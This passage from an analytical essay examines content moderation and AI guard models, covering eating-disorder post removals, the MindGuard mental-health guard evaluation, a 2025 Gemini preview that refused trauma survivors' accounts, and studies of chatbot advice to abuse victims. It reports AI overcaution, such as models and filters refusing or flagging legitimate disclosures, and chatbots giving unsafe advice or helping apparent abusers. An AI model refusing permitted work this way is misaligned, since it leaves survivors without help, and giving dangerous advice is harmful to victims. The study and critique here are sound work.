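I find this persuasive as a description, less so as proof that moderation caused the difference.

The platforms differ in many other ways, and Reddit's ban had removed the worst forums before the period the data cover. Some members of those forums moved to other sites, so part of what looks like Twitter's failure may result from Reddit's ban.

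Removing posts also harms the people who wrote them. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities. Grace was posting on Instagram about trying to regain weight. Instagram took down one of her selfies because she looked too thin, which left her feeling "unworthy to be seen". Andrea reread her old posts during recovery, like a diary, to check whether her obsessive thoughts were becoming less frequent. When Reddit banned the forum r/ProED, she lost those posts and the advice that other members had written for bad days.

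Several interviewees became more guarded afterwards. Tumblr deleted Dani's blog after a stranger had asked her to take down a post about her body. She never learned which post had caused the deletion, or whether a person or a program had made the decision. She kept using such sites but hardly wrote anything. "I just kind of lurk," she told the interviewers. Marie, who lost an account she had kept for nearly ten years, received the number of an eating disorder helpline and felt insulted, because to her it meant "Now please go away".

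Since everyone in the study had lost something, it can't show how common these experiences are, or how many people were spared harm by a post's removal. Lerman and colleagues accept that very strict moderation can silence personal accounts and remove support, but such posts are hard to tell apart from harmful ones. Gerrard (2018), in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, asks at what point a photograph of a thin body becomes promotion, and whether people would judge a man's body the same way. Grace's selfie and a picture meant to inspire weight loss may look identical. The difference is in what she wrote elsewhere on her account, which a moderator or classifier that sees one image at a time will miss.

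### Disabled users and the choice of a warning

*Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier findings that platforms leave abuse of disabled people online while mistakenly removing legitimate posts about disability. The results of the 2024 audit fit these findings quite well. Most of the services often missed hatred of disabled people, while Google's flagged many harmless statements about them.

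Heung and colleagues interviewed 23 disabled social media users and showed them designs for filters that would hide abuse from their own view only. Most preferred to choose which types of abuse to filter, because a general "toxicity" setting gave them little idea of what it would hide. They expected AI filters to hide words that disabled people have reclaimed. They also preferred warnings to removal, because a warning would let them decide whether to look. The participants saw only mock-ups, and they might choose differently after using a working filter for a month.

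*Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature divided over warnings. Supporters say they let people prepare themselves, while critics say they encourage avoidance or raise anxiety. But a warning at least leaves the post up, so readers can choose whether to read it.

### What changes when nobody else reads the message

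Some of this applies directly to chatbots, because the services in the audit accept prompts as well as posts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's service also filters hate speech for ChatGPT. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers had GPT write 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them.

The training problem also applies to guard models. If the word "rape" appears in a guard model's training data mainly in requests for violent pornography, the model will learn to treat it as Jigsaw's classifier treated "gay". Adding harmless examples should help, but Wikipedia articles can't substitute for disclosures of assault. The people labelling these examples would also need context. Sap and colleagues changed people's ratings by telling them one more fact about the author, and a rater who sees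 only a single sentence about an assault doesn't have that information.

Social media moderation and AI input filters make similar mistakes when context is lost. A surgery photo makes sense in a support group but looks like pornography outside it, and a paragraph from a police statement looks like violent erotica to a filter that ignores the previous message. A chat system is better placed to avoid these mistakes because it has the whole conversation and can ask the user about the context, which no platform does before it deletes a photo.

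Chatbot refusals probably also lead people to censor themselves, as social media moderation does. But people refused by a chatbot have no followers or public archive to lose, so they may react differently from people who lost a blog.

The biggest difference is the audience. Contagion needs a reader. A post about someone's own starvation can reach thousands of teenagers, but the same words typed to a chatbot reach nobody who could imitate them. Likewise, a slur in a private prompt has no target on the other side of the screen. A toxicity classifier estimates whether a text would hurt or drive away the people who read it, and for most prompts that is simply the wrong question. (It becomes the right one again if the user wants help with something to publish.)

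The harm a prompt can lead to depends on the answer. A person with an eating disorder who asks about losing weight could get a dangerous diet or a gentle question about how they have been eating. A chatbot that readily answered every such question could supply the tips and encouragement that members of a pro-anorexia forum once gave each other, at any hour and with no other member to object. A chat company therefore has a reason to look closely at these messages, but much less reason to stop them before the model has answered, because it can check the answer instead.

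Delays also matter more for chatbots than for comment sections. Dixon and colleagues point out that a biased model need not treat anyone unfairly. If a website uses it to decide which comments a human should review first, comments containing "gay" might even appear sooner than others. Comments can wait for that review, but someone who writes to a chatbot expects a reply in seconds. Holding their message until the next morning has the same effect that night as blocking it. However, they usually still have the text they typed, whereas Andrea's diary was gone.

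People whose posts are removed usually get a notice and some way to appeal, though both are often poor. Among the 20 people whom Feuston and colleagues interviewed, only Grace got an account back, and only after agreeing to delete the offending posts and change what she posted. But notices let users know that something has happened, and without them researchers could not have run surveys like Haimson's. Disputes over posts can also become public. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes a case in which Instagram removed posts showing two transgender users without shirts. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, invited public comments, and other transgender users wrote in about the rule. A blocked prompt, however, is private, so two people whose messages were blocked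 by the same bad rule have no easy way to find each other.

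## General-purpose guard models in mental health conversations

In February 2026 Farinhas and colleagues at Sword Health, a digital health company, tested how well guard models use the context of a conversation when people talk about their mental health. They argue that general-purpose guards detect sensitive subjects instead of present risk, and they trained two guards, both called MindGuard, to detect that risk better. This was a laboratory test, so it measured flags and blocked no real users.

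### Sensitive subjects and present risk

Someone who attempted suicide ten years ago and someone who plans to attempt it tonight may use much the same words. A guard model that detects the subject of suicide flags both, although a guard meant to detect risk should flag only the second person.

Subject detection also misses some dangerous messages because they don't mention a dangerous subject. In Sword Health's announcement of MindGuard, Farinhas and colleagues cite "She pushes me, so I push her back", which may describe the abuse of an elderly relative. No word in it would trigger a keyword block. Conversely, "I feel like I'm drowning" sounds like an emergency but is often a figure of speech.

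With the help of clinical psychologists, the researchers defined three labels for user messages:

- Safe messages show no imminent risk to the user or anyone else. They include stress about work, symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts, and accounts of past trauma.
- Self-harm messages show an imminent risk of suicide or self-injury. "I want to end it" is one example. A past attempt belongs here only if the user links it to suicidal thoughts they have now.
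- Harm-to-others messages include threats against a particular person, and abuse or neglect of a child or other dependant by the user.

Risk to self and risk to others have separate labels because clinicians have different duties for each. A suicidal patient needs a safety plan, while a threat against somebody else can oblige a clinician to warn or report.

Someone whose partner is hitting them this week is harder to classify than someone describing a past assault. The instructions for labelling MindGuard's training data are to go by what the user is saying or planning, "not what they're experiencing from others". A victim in present danger therefore fits neither of the unsafe labels. This avoids a false alarm, but it also means no flag will prompt the system to offer help.

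Other developers draw this line differently. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by their employer, the health technology company Verily, and counted abuse as a crisis. One of their crisis messages is from someone "always walking on eggshells when he's around". Under MindGuard's labels, that message would probably count as safe, so the two companies' tests could score the same guard decision differently.

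### Sixty-seven role-played conversations

To build a test set, ten licensed clinical psychologists played patients in text chats with a language model that acted as a therapist. They worked from character descriptions, such as a divorced social worker who sleeps badly or a retired lawyer who has lost his sense of purpose. They played both low-risk and high-risk versions. Each chat lasted 25 minutes and included at least ten messages from the psychologist.

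Three other psychologists then labelled every patient message in 67 of these conversations, with the majority deciding each label. They saw the conversation up to each message but not the model's reply to it. They labelled 1,092 of the 1,134 messages as safe, 20 as self-harm and 22 as harm to others. The 42 unsafe messages (3.7%) came from 17 conversations.

All three psychologists gave the same label to 94.4% of turns. That sounds close to perfect, but it's easy to agree when almost everything is safe. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

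$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often pairs of raters disagreed, and $D_e$ is how often they would have disagreed if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The psychologists' alpha was 0.57.

The two figures are consistent. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 turns. If each of those was a two-to-one vote, two of the three possible pairs of raters disagreed on it, which makes the observed disagreement, $D_o$, about 3.7%. An alpha of 0.57 then requires an expected disagreement, $D_e$, of about 8.7%. Pairs of raters labelling at random would therefore have agreed about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the psychologists.

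The same arithmetic suggests that, if every dispute was between safe and unsafe, one of the three psychologists chose safe for about 18 of the 42 unsafe turns. When a guard "missed" one of those turns, its label matched a licensed clinician's.

This probably comes from the task itself, not careless labelling. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists independently rate 94 messages. The two agreed on whether the reply should include a crisis resource, such as a helpline, for 80 messages, but their full sets of ratings matched for only 41.

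### Training on invented patients

Real messages of this kind are rare, so Farinhas and colleagues generated their training data:

1. They wrote about 300 scenarios with clinicians' help. In one, a person wonders whether to leave a career of ten years and never says anything unsafe. In another, lonely small talk leads to a statement of suicidal intent in the eighth message.
2. A language model called GLM-4.6 played the patient. Two models trained for mental health conversations played the therapist without seeing the scenario.
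3. GLM-4.6 then labelled the patient's messages. It did this five times over, and the most common label won.
4. The researchers used the resulting 5,812 messages to retrain two sizes of an existing guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

When GLM-4.6 labelled a message, it also had the patient's later messages, which a guard in use never has. It was instructed to judge each message on its own content, but a vague remark surely looks more sinister to a reader who knows that a threat follows. Training on these labels may make a guard more sensitive to early hints, including some that aren't followed by a threat.

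About 38% of the training messages were labeled unsafe, ten times the share in the test set. Training on that mix may also make a model too quick to label messages unsafe.

### False alarms when every guard catches 90%

Guards differ in how readily they flag, so the main comparison set each guard's threshold so that it caught 90% of the unsafe turns, then counted the safe turns it flagged. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard received written definitions based on MindGuard's labels, while Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard used their own categories. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size, and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

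| Guard model | Safe turns flagged at 90% recall | False alarms among 1,092 safe turns | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82.2% | 898 | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.3% | 779 | 5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 21.9% | 239 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 15.0% | 164 | 19% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 92 | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 72 | 35% |
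| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 45 | 46% |
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 34 | 53% |

The last column is low because safe turns outnumber unsafe ones by 26 to 1. A guard that flags 90% of unsafe turns and only 5% of safe ones would flag 38 of the 42 unsafe turns and 55 of the 1,092 safe turns, so 55 of its 93 alarms would be false.

A guard with 90% recall has to flag fewer than about 3.5% of safe turns (38 divided by 1,092) for most of its alarms to be true. Only the larger MindGuard meets this threshold, with 38 true alarms and 34 false ones. Raising its recall to 95% increases its false-positive rate to 5.4%. At that setting it catches 40 unsafe turns but flags 59 safe ones, so most of its alarms are false.

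The psychologists also deliberately played high-risk patients, so unsafe messages are probably rarer in ordinary use. If 1% of messages were unsafe, the larger MindGuard at 90% recall would correctly flag about 90 messages in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 307.

A false-positive rate of 3.1% gives roughly a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of 17 safe messages, about the average length in the test set, if the errors are independent. Users can tolerate that rate if a flag leads the chatbot to ask a gentle question, but if a flag ends the conversation, the product is useless for therapy. A developer can also run a slower check on only the flagged messages, as the mental health app Ash does with its two-stage detector.

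### The same guards at their default settings

The two worst figures in the table deserve some suspicion, since nobody would run a filter that flags 82% of safe messages. Farinhas and colleagues also published each guard's verdicts without any adjusted threshold, and these tell a different story:

| Guard model | Safe turns flagged (of 1,092) | Self-harm turns missed (of 20) | Harm-to-others turns missed (of 22) |
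|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| MindGuard 4B | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| MindGuard 8B | 32 | 5 | 0 |

With its threshold unadjusted, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 14 safe turns instead of 898. It missed 16 unsafe turns, and some of those evidently scored so low that a threshold lenient enough to catch them would also flag nearly everything else. Sword Health advertises a "2 to 26×" reduction in false positives. The 26 comes from comparing MindGuard with this model at 898 false positives, and the 2 comes from comparing it with Llama Guard 3 8B, the best of the general-purpose guards. The lower number describes what MindGuard adds much more fairly.

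At default settings, MindGuard raised more false alarms than any general-purpose guard in this table. Someone describing an old trauma would, on average, have been less likely to be wrongly flagged by Llama Guard 3 8B, which flagged 1% of safe turns but missed half of the unsafe ones.

MindGuard's advantage at these settings also came entirely from the harm-to-others category. The larger MindGuard caught all 22 of those turns, while the larger gpt-oss-safeguard missed seven. MindGuard was no better at detecting when a user was at risk of self-harm. Both guards missed 5 of the 20 self-harm turns, and they wrongly labelled 13 and 12 safe turns as self-harm, respectively. MindGuard is a far smaller model, though, which is useful because Farinhas and colleagues consider the large reasoning models too slow and expensive to check messages in real time.

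The evidence supports only part of the claim about subjects and risk. When given suitable definitions, the general-purpose guards rarely flagged safe turns in a set of therapy conversations full of sensitive subjects. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which used their own categories, fit the claim better, although their figures also depend on an adjusted threshold. Farinhas and colleagues do not break the false alarms down by type, so their results don't show how many involved past trauma, metaphors or something else.

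Sword Health also wrote the definitions for its competitors, and Llama Guard's were rather unfair. Its instructions were to flag hopelessness, withdrawal and loss of interest. These are common symptoms of depression, which the test counts as safe unless the person also has suicidal thoughts, so a guard would lose points for following those instructions.

Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly change what it flags. Hu had general-purpose models answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it through, then swapped the letters. On a set of everyday moral judgements, the swap cut the share of harmless items that Gemma-2-9B flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of harmful items it missed from 6% to 46%. These were not guard models, but the results show how much a comparison can depend on how the prompt is written.

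### How other tests compare

Safety-Flag (Hu, September 2026) is useful here because Hu was not selling a guard model. It collects about 1,400 items from seven existing safety benchmarks, and Hu ran four dedicated guards and six general-purpose models on the same items. The table leaves out one benchmark, on moral judgements, which the guards were not built for.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
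|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma raised the fewest false alarms but missed far more harmful items than the general-purpose models did on average. WildGuard and Aegis did better than that average on both counts, though each had seen some of the test material, or data much like it, in training. Llama Guard 3 8B also had few false alarms and many misses in Sword Health's test, so two different teams have found it too permissive.

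The harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents also comes from Safety-Flag. Two general-purpose models wrongly flagged it, but Hu does not report how the dedicated guards classified it. The sentence is a good example of a subject mistaken for a risk, but it does not prove that guard models make the same mistake. None of the seven benchmarks is about mental health.

The test by Nelson and colleagues shows more clearly how the choice of harmless messages affects the result. Their main dataset had 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 harmless ones on topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. OpenAI's moderation model raised one false alarm and missed 523 crisis messages, partly because the dataset included types of crisis that the model was not designed to find. A guard model from NVIDIA raised 220 false alarms and missed 217 crisis messages. Verily's filter made 16 errors in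 total.

But a message about picking up a prescription hardly tests whether a filter can distinguish distress from danger. The researchers also tested the filters on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, which they describe as related to mental health. On these messages, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1% for Verily's filter and from 0.1% to 10.1% for OpenAI's model. If 1% of messages were crises, 56% of the alarms from Verily's filter would be true at the lower rate and 7% at the higher one. A developer who tests a filter on small talk and billing questions will greatly underestimate how often it interrupts people who are talking about their feelings.

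*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models react to wording. Four general-purpose models judged texts by one criterion at a time, such as offensive wording or harmful intent. In a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% of those with offensive wording but only 25% of those with harmful intent, while GPT-5.2 found 94% and 33%. Both models also flagged many comments whose strong language was mild, joking or quoted. In conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.2 found 73% of the texts with harmful intent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 16%, compared with 84% of those with offensive wording. The correct answers were based on another language model's scores, though five human raters mostly agreed with them in a check.

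Indirect signs of distress seem to cause the same trouble. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four chat models, now out of date, on 17 scenarios. On average, they recognised 37% of explicit crisis statements but only 14% of masked ones, such as "don't know how much longer". The exact percentages mean little because there were so few scenarios and another language model judged the responses, but all four models did worse on the masked statements.

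### What the MindGuard results can support

Sword Health designed the labels, generated the training data, wrote the instructions for the competing models and ran the test. It also released its models and test data so others can check the results, which is more than most vendors do. The company's stake in the results matters most where the test design gives MindGuard an advantage that readers could easily miss.

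In the adversarial test, for example, a language model played patients who revealed suicidal plans or threats partway through each of 725 conversations, and the therapist model received a warning whenever a guard flagged a message. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist and no guard, the therapist failed to respond to the danger in 25.1% of conversations. This fell to 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard and to about 14% with the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. However, every conversation was designed to contain a crisis, so a guard that flagged every message would have done very well. The test measures the benefit of catching more danger but not the harm caused by false alarms. GLM-4.6 also played the patients, labeled MindGuard's training data and served as the judge, so any bias in how it assesses risk could affect the whole experiment.

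The main test set has only 42 unsafe turns, so one more miss lowers recall by 2.4 percentage points. Turns from the same conversation also tend to be easy or hard together. At 95% recall, the false-positive rates of the two MindGuard models, 5.4% and 5.5%, differ by a single message.

The patients were not real either. The psychologists who played them know what warning signs look like and may express them more clearly than a frightened person would. Guards can also struggle with unfamiliar text. Zhang and Ren report in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* that detectors trained on people's social media posts did reasonably well in tests of similar material, but refused so much harmless text in real use that they became almost unusable. Their example is a self-harm detector. MindGuard learned from machine-written patients, so it could have the reverse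 problem with human ones.

False alarms also occur when clinicians have the final say on the rules. Lyu and colleagues had two clinicians finalise four safety rules for a chatbot's replies, one of which requires a crisis resource when a user may be in danger. A language model extracted facts from each conversation, and a program applied the rules to those facts. This system is an output filter, but it has to assess the user's message to check the reply. The system wrongly required a crisis resource in 39 of 81 cases (48%), compared with 28% when the same language model applied the rules directly.

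Much of the excess caution came from a default setting that treated users as at risk whenever their risk was unknown. On 500 borderline health prompts, the program left only 56 replies unchanged and added a line recommending professional help to 364. The researchers showed the two clinicians the drawbacks of this caution, and both clinicians chose to keep it.

Their choice makes more sense when the result is an extra line of advice than when it is a blocked reply, but a scheme with only "safe" and "unsafe" makes it hard to treat the two differently. The mental health company SonderMind (2026) has a middle category for disclosures without an active crisis. In these cases, the chatbot shows resources and continues the conversation.

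## The 2025 Gemini update and an app for trauma survivors

In May 2025 a developer posted an angry message on Google's forum for people who build on its AI models. His app turned survivors' written accounts of rape and other trauma into structured reports for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. It ran on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. According to the post, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the app worked until Google released a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused to engage with survivors' accounts or gave them "hollow boilerplate", even with every filter disabled.

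The developer was evidently Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Brisbane, who gave the same account to the news site The Register. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps, and that some of them got stuck during intake interviews while a client was describing what had happened. The model had also begun to refuse general mental health support. He knew of another developer's app, InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, which was now telling users that their experiences were too explicit to process.

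### A model that changed under the same name

Google names its preview versions by date. Darcy's trouble began with the 6 May version, 05-06, which replaced 03-25. A forum thread, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), quotes Google's announcement that the March version "now points to the most recent version", so developers needed to take no action. An app that requested the March model by name would therefore get the May one.

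Developers on the forum called this a silent switch, though a blog post had mentioned it in a sentence that was easy to miss. In the thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer described spending hours looking for a bug in their own code because they had requested the March version and got replies labelled as the May one. Others found that Vertex AI, Google's separate service for cloud customers, still ran the real March model. They had sent both versions the same prompts with the randomness turned down, and the outputs clearly differed. One of them suggested that people with broken apps move to Vertex, though there is no public record of whether Darcy did.

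Google told reporters that it knew of Darcy's complaint but did not explain what caused the refusals. According to the title of the thread about the switch, Google formally responded after eight days, but a developer who tried the next version in June wrote that Google still hadn't clarified whether developers could rely on a dated name. A user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* had received an email from Google giving 19 June 2025 as the May version's last day. The model that Darcy complained about therefore lasted about six weeks, and neither he nor Google seems to have reported whether the app worked on its successor.

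One forum member answered Darcy that, to their knowledge, the May version was an experimental model meant for feedback and testing, not production use. That's fair, since Google can change or withdraw a preview at any time, and an app that people use in the middle of interviews about rape shouldn't depend on one without a plan for when it fails. But the version that had worked was also a preview, and Darcy says he had met Google staff several times and was setting up a five-figure monthly contract when the refusals began. The reply also addresses only stability, and a finished model that refused the same accounts would be no better for survivors.

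### What "off" turns off

Gemini's adjustable filters are classifiers that sit outside the model. The current version of Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories that a developer can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get round the safety filters. For each category, the developer can block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, block content with a medium or high probability, block content with a low probability or above, or turn the filter off.

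Google's levels rate how likely a text is to be unsafe, while Microsoft's rate how severe it is. Google's guide warns that a text that could do serious harm may still get a low rating. A sexual-content classifier will rate a plain account of a rape as very likely to be sexual, so a developer who relaxes the filter to "high only" mostly helps survivors whose wording is ambiguous. Survivors who describe the assault clearly, as the police will want, may still be blocked until the developer turns the filter off.

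Google has also changed its definition of the sexual category. In 2025 it was "references to sexual acts or other lewd content". A survivor's statement refers to sexual acts, so flagging it would have been correct under that definition, as it would be under Microsoft's. The current wording, "sexually explicit material", is narrower but could still cover a detailed statement.

Other protections stay on whatever the developer does. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples, and says these protections apply to both prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists two filters on responses that developers can't configure, one for child sexual abuse material and one for personally identifiable information. Developers shouldn't be able to turn off the first, but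 an adult who describes being abused at nine is writing about the sexual abuse of a child, and a report for the police is full of names and addresses. Either filter could plausibly stop a legitimate report. Google gives no figures on how often that happens.

Companies also train models to decline certain requests, and filter settings don't change what the models learn from that training. Starting with Gemini 2.5, Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default, citing "the model's inherent safety". In effect, Google now relies on the model itself for much of what the filters used to do. If that default applied by May 2025, Darcy's "off" settings changed nothing because the filters were already off.

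| Layer | Can the app's developer turn it off? | What comes back when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's built-in protections | No | An error |
| Google's adjustable filters | Yes | An error with the code "safety" |
| The Gemini model | No | An ordinary reply that declines or says nothing useful |
| The app's own filter | Yes | Whatever the developer has written |

How firmly a model can hold to such a rule is visible in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which had models state their safety policies. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, stated that it would refuse any request that "depicts, describes, or promotes sexual violence in any form", with no exceptions and regardless of framing. If it follows that rule, it will turn away a police statement with no filter running at all. (Models don't always follow the rules they state, which is why the study audits them.)

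### Which layer stopped the survivors

Darcy's post seems to describe refusals by the model. He writes that "the model won't talk to them" and that survivors got the reply "I can't help with that". A filter returns an error, not a stock reply. Techzine instead reports that the content was "automatically blocked" and that the update seemed to have made the filter settings unusable, which would be a fault in the filters. It also describes the settings at one point as "fully enabled", the reverse of what the post says, which is probably a slip but shows how loosely people use these words.

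The app had its own safety filter, which users could switch off, and that filter could also have failed. Some of the trouble may have had little to do with safety. Other developers in the thread about the model change reported that the May version lost track of long texts, sometimes skipped its reasoning step and needed heavily rewritten instructions. These problems could have caused empty reports in an app whose instructions suited the March model, but they hardly explain a flat refusal.

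A few raw responses from Gemini would have helped a lot to settle this, because a developer can easily tell an error code from a polite refusal. Sending the same redacted account to both versions on Vertex AI with the same settings would also have helped. Darcy offered to share redacted examples, but neither his thread nor Techzine's report contains any.

Darcy is also the only source for what is known about the harm, including the report about InnerPiece and the stories of interrupted interviews. No survivor or therapist speaks in the post or in Techzine's article. Darcy had a contract at stake, which gave him a reason to press Google in public as hard as he could. His account is still believable, because it is specific, he gave it within days, and a cautious model could easily refuse explicit accounts of rape. But we can't tell from it how many survivors were turned away, or what share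 of their accounts the app still handled.

### No measured rate for survivors

No one seems to have published measurements of whether filters and models stop accounts of sexual or domestic abuse more often than other legitimate messages.

*Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026), written for Our Wave, an American organisation for survivors of sexual harm, reports that no validated benchmark exists for how chatbots respond to survivors of sexual violence. Our Wave is in the early stages of designing one. Holden cites a survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four were using chatbots to help process their experiences. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls.

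Developers of counselling tools have reported false positives but haven't counted them. In *Building chatbot that needs to respond to user messages that are censored*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ziqizhang described a chatbot for people who had experienced harassment at work or university. OpenAI's moderation had wrongly flagged messages "a few times" during experiments. At least one flag was on a message about self-harm from a program playing the user, so these tests of a prototype can't show how often real people's messages would be wrongly flagged.

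The nearest published evidence comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, in which Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had two small Llama models list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence in and around Washington. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words, and the researchers mostly gave the models one paragraph at a time. They report that the models' guardrails led to "substantial narrative erasure", so the analysis left out parts of what the men had said.

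The models ran on the university's own servers, so the interviews didn't pass through any provider's filter. The study is therefore a much clearer example than Darcy's of guardrails that no filter setting can turn off. It still doesn't answer the question about survivors of sexual or domestic abuse. The study had no matching set of harmless interviews for comparison, the men talked about retaliation and risky sex as well as their injuries, and the models were far smaller and older than any a commercial app would use today.

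Anyone who builds a test will need to know how survivors write. Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence online, learned this from a chatbot it ran from 2017 to 2020. In *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors*, Hussain and Spencer report that most people don't type "I am facing domestic abuse". They ask "Why does my husband hurt me?" or how to get a mother-in-law's approval. Speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Urdu and Bangla often switched to English for the words "rape" and "consent". A test set written in formal legal language would miss most of this, and might underestimate how well a filter works for people who hint and overestimate how well it works for people who mix languages.

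### Why a company might refuse anyway

McGlynn and colleagues also explain why a company might hesitate to let customers switch off a model's tendency to avoid sexual violence. They found chatbot services with millions of users that let adults act out rape and incest with few restrictions. One, Chub AI, suggested "violent rape" and "domestic abuse" as standard categories. The researchers argue that such roleplay can be a rehearsal for abuse, and that models trained on the resulting chats may reproduce it. They also describe chatbots giving people detailed, personal advice on stalking.

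Darcy asked Google to restore settings based on the user's consent. But consent doesn't distinguish trauma survivors from people who want a rape scene, because both consent. The difference is in the app's purpose, which a company can check before it signs a contract but can't determine from a single message.

### Answers that get through

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots refused none of the victims' questions but gave many bad answers. The study looked at abuse by a partner or ex-partner who uses technology to spy, harass or control. Researchers at New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison collected questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and chose 193 that covered 17 types of abuse. They judged 139 to be sincere requests for help. The other 54 seemed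 to come from abusers.

They put the questions to four chatbots. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are general-purpose models. Ruth, built on Claude, and Aimee, built on GPT, are services for abuse victims, and the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Experts rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139 sincere questions and each other chatbot's answers to 43 of them, for a total of 268 answers. They checked each answer's accuracy and completeness against an average of about three trusted sources, and judged whether following it could put the person in danger.

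Of the 268 answers, 86% failed at least one of the three criteria. (The study's introduction gives 81%.) The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, and 88% of Aimee's answers were incomplete. The two specialised services did no better overall than the general models.

The safety failures were mostly missing warnings. In 88 cases the chatbot didn't warn the person against tipping off the abuser before collecting evidence, and in 80 it didn't mention that a change might provoke him. Changing a password is sensible after an ordinary hack, but a man who has been reading his wife's messages will notice when he's locked out, and she may be in the next room. Some advice was also wrong. The chatbots suggested a VPN, which hides a device's internet address, 21 times for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on the phone. Three of them suggested jamming or faking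 GPS signals on five occasions, although jamming is illegal in the United States.

The standard was strict, since one missing warning could make an answer unsafe. But the researchers' prompt told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim of partner abuse who needed safety put first. Most people wouldn't type that, and in early trials with simpler prompts the models' answers often neglected safety. The figures may well overstate how safe the general models of that time were for ordinary users. Each test was also a single question and answer, so the chatbot couldn't ask who else used the phone.

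Victims were much less critical. In a survey, 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse gave 570 ratings of the chatbots' answers. Depending on the chatbot, participants reported at least some confidence in following the advice in 72% to about 87% of ratings. Aimee scored highest on confidence, although experts had judged its answers unsafe most often. Ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and the rest, but only 22 answers were perfect, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Many participants did see the danger of escalation. One thought that getting her own phone plan would be hard because her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed it.

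All four chatbots could help abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of the questions that seemed to come from them. (If that figure covers only the 49 questions on which experts checked those two services, it means four out of six.) Answering every question about stalking helps abusers as well as victims, but a filter that blocked the subject would also stop victims from getting help.

A later test found similar problems in these models' successors. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions from a Reddit forum for stalking victims to five chatbots in September 2025. They labelled 49 of the 250 answers (19.6%) as damaging, meaning they could increase danger or destroy evidence. For example, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Ruth recommended unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages. The two teams defined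 unsafe advice differently, so the drop from the earlier study is not a measure of progress.

The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google offered to the public by then was one of the five. It answered most of the questions and got the highest ratings for empathy, which suggests that Google hadn't trained it to avoid victims in general. But these questions were about trackers and hacked accounts, and an explicit description of a rape is a harder test.

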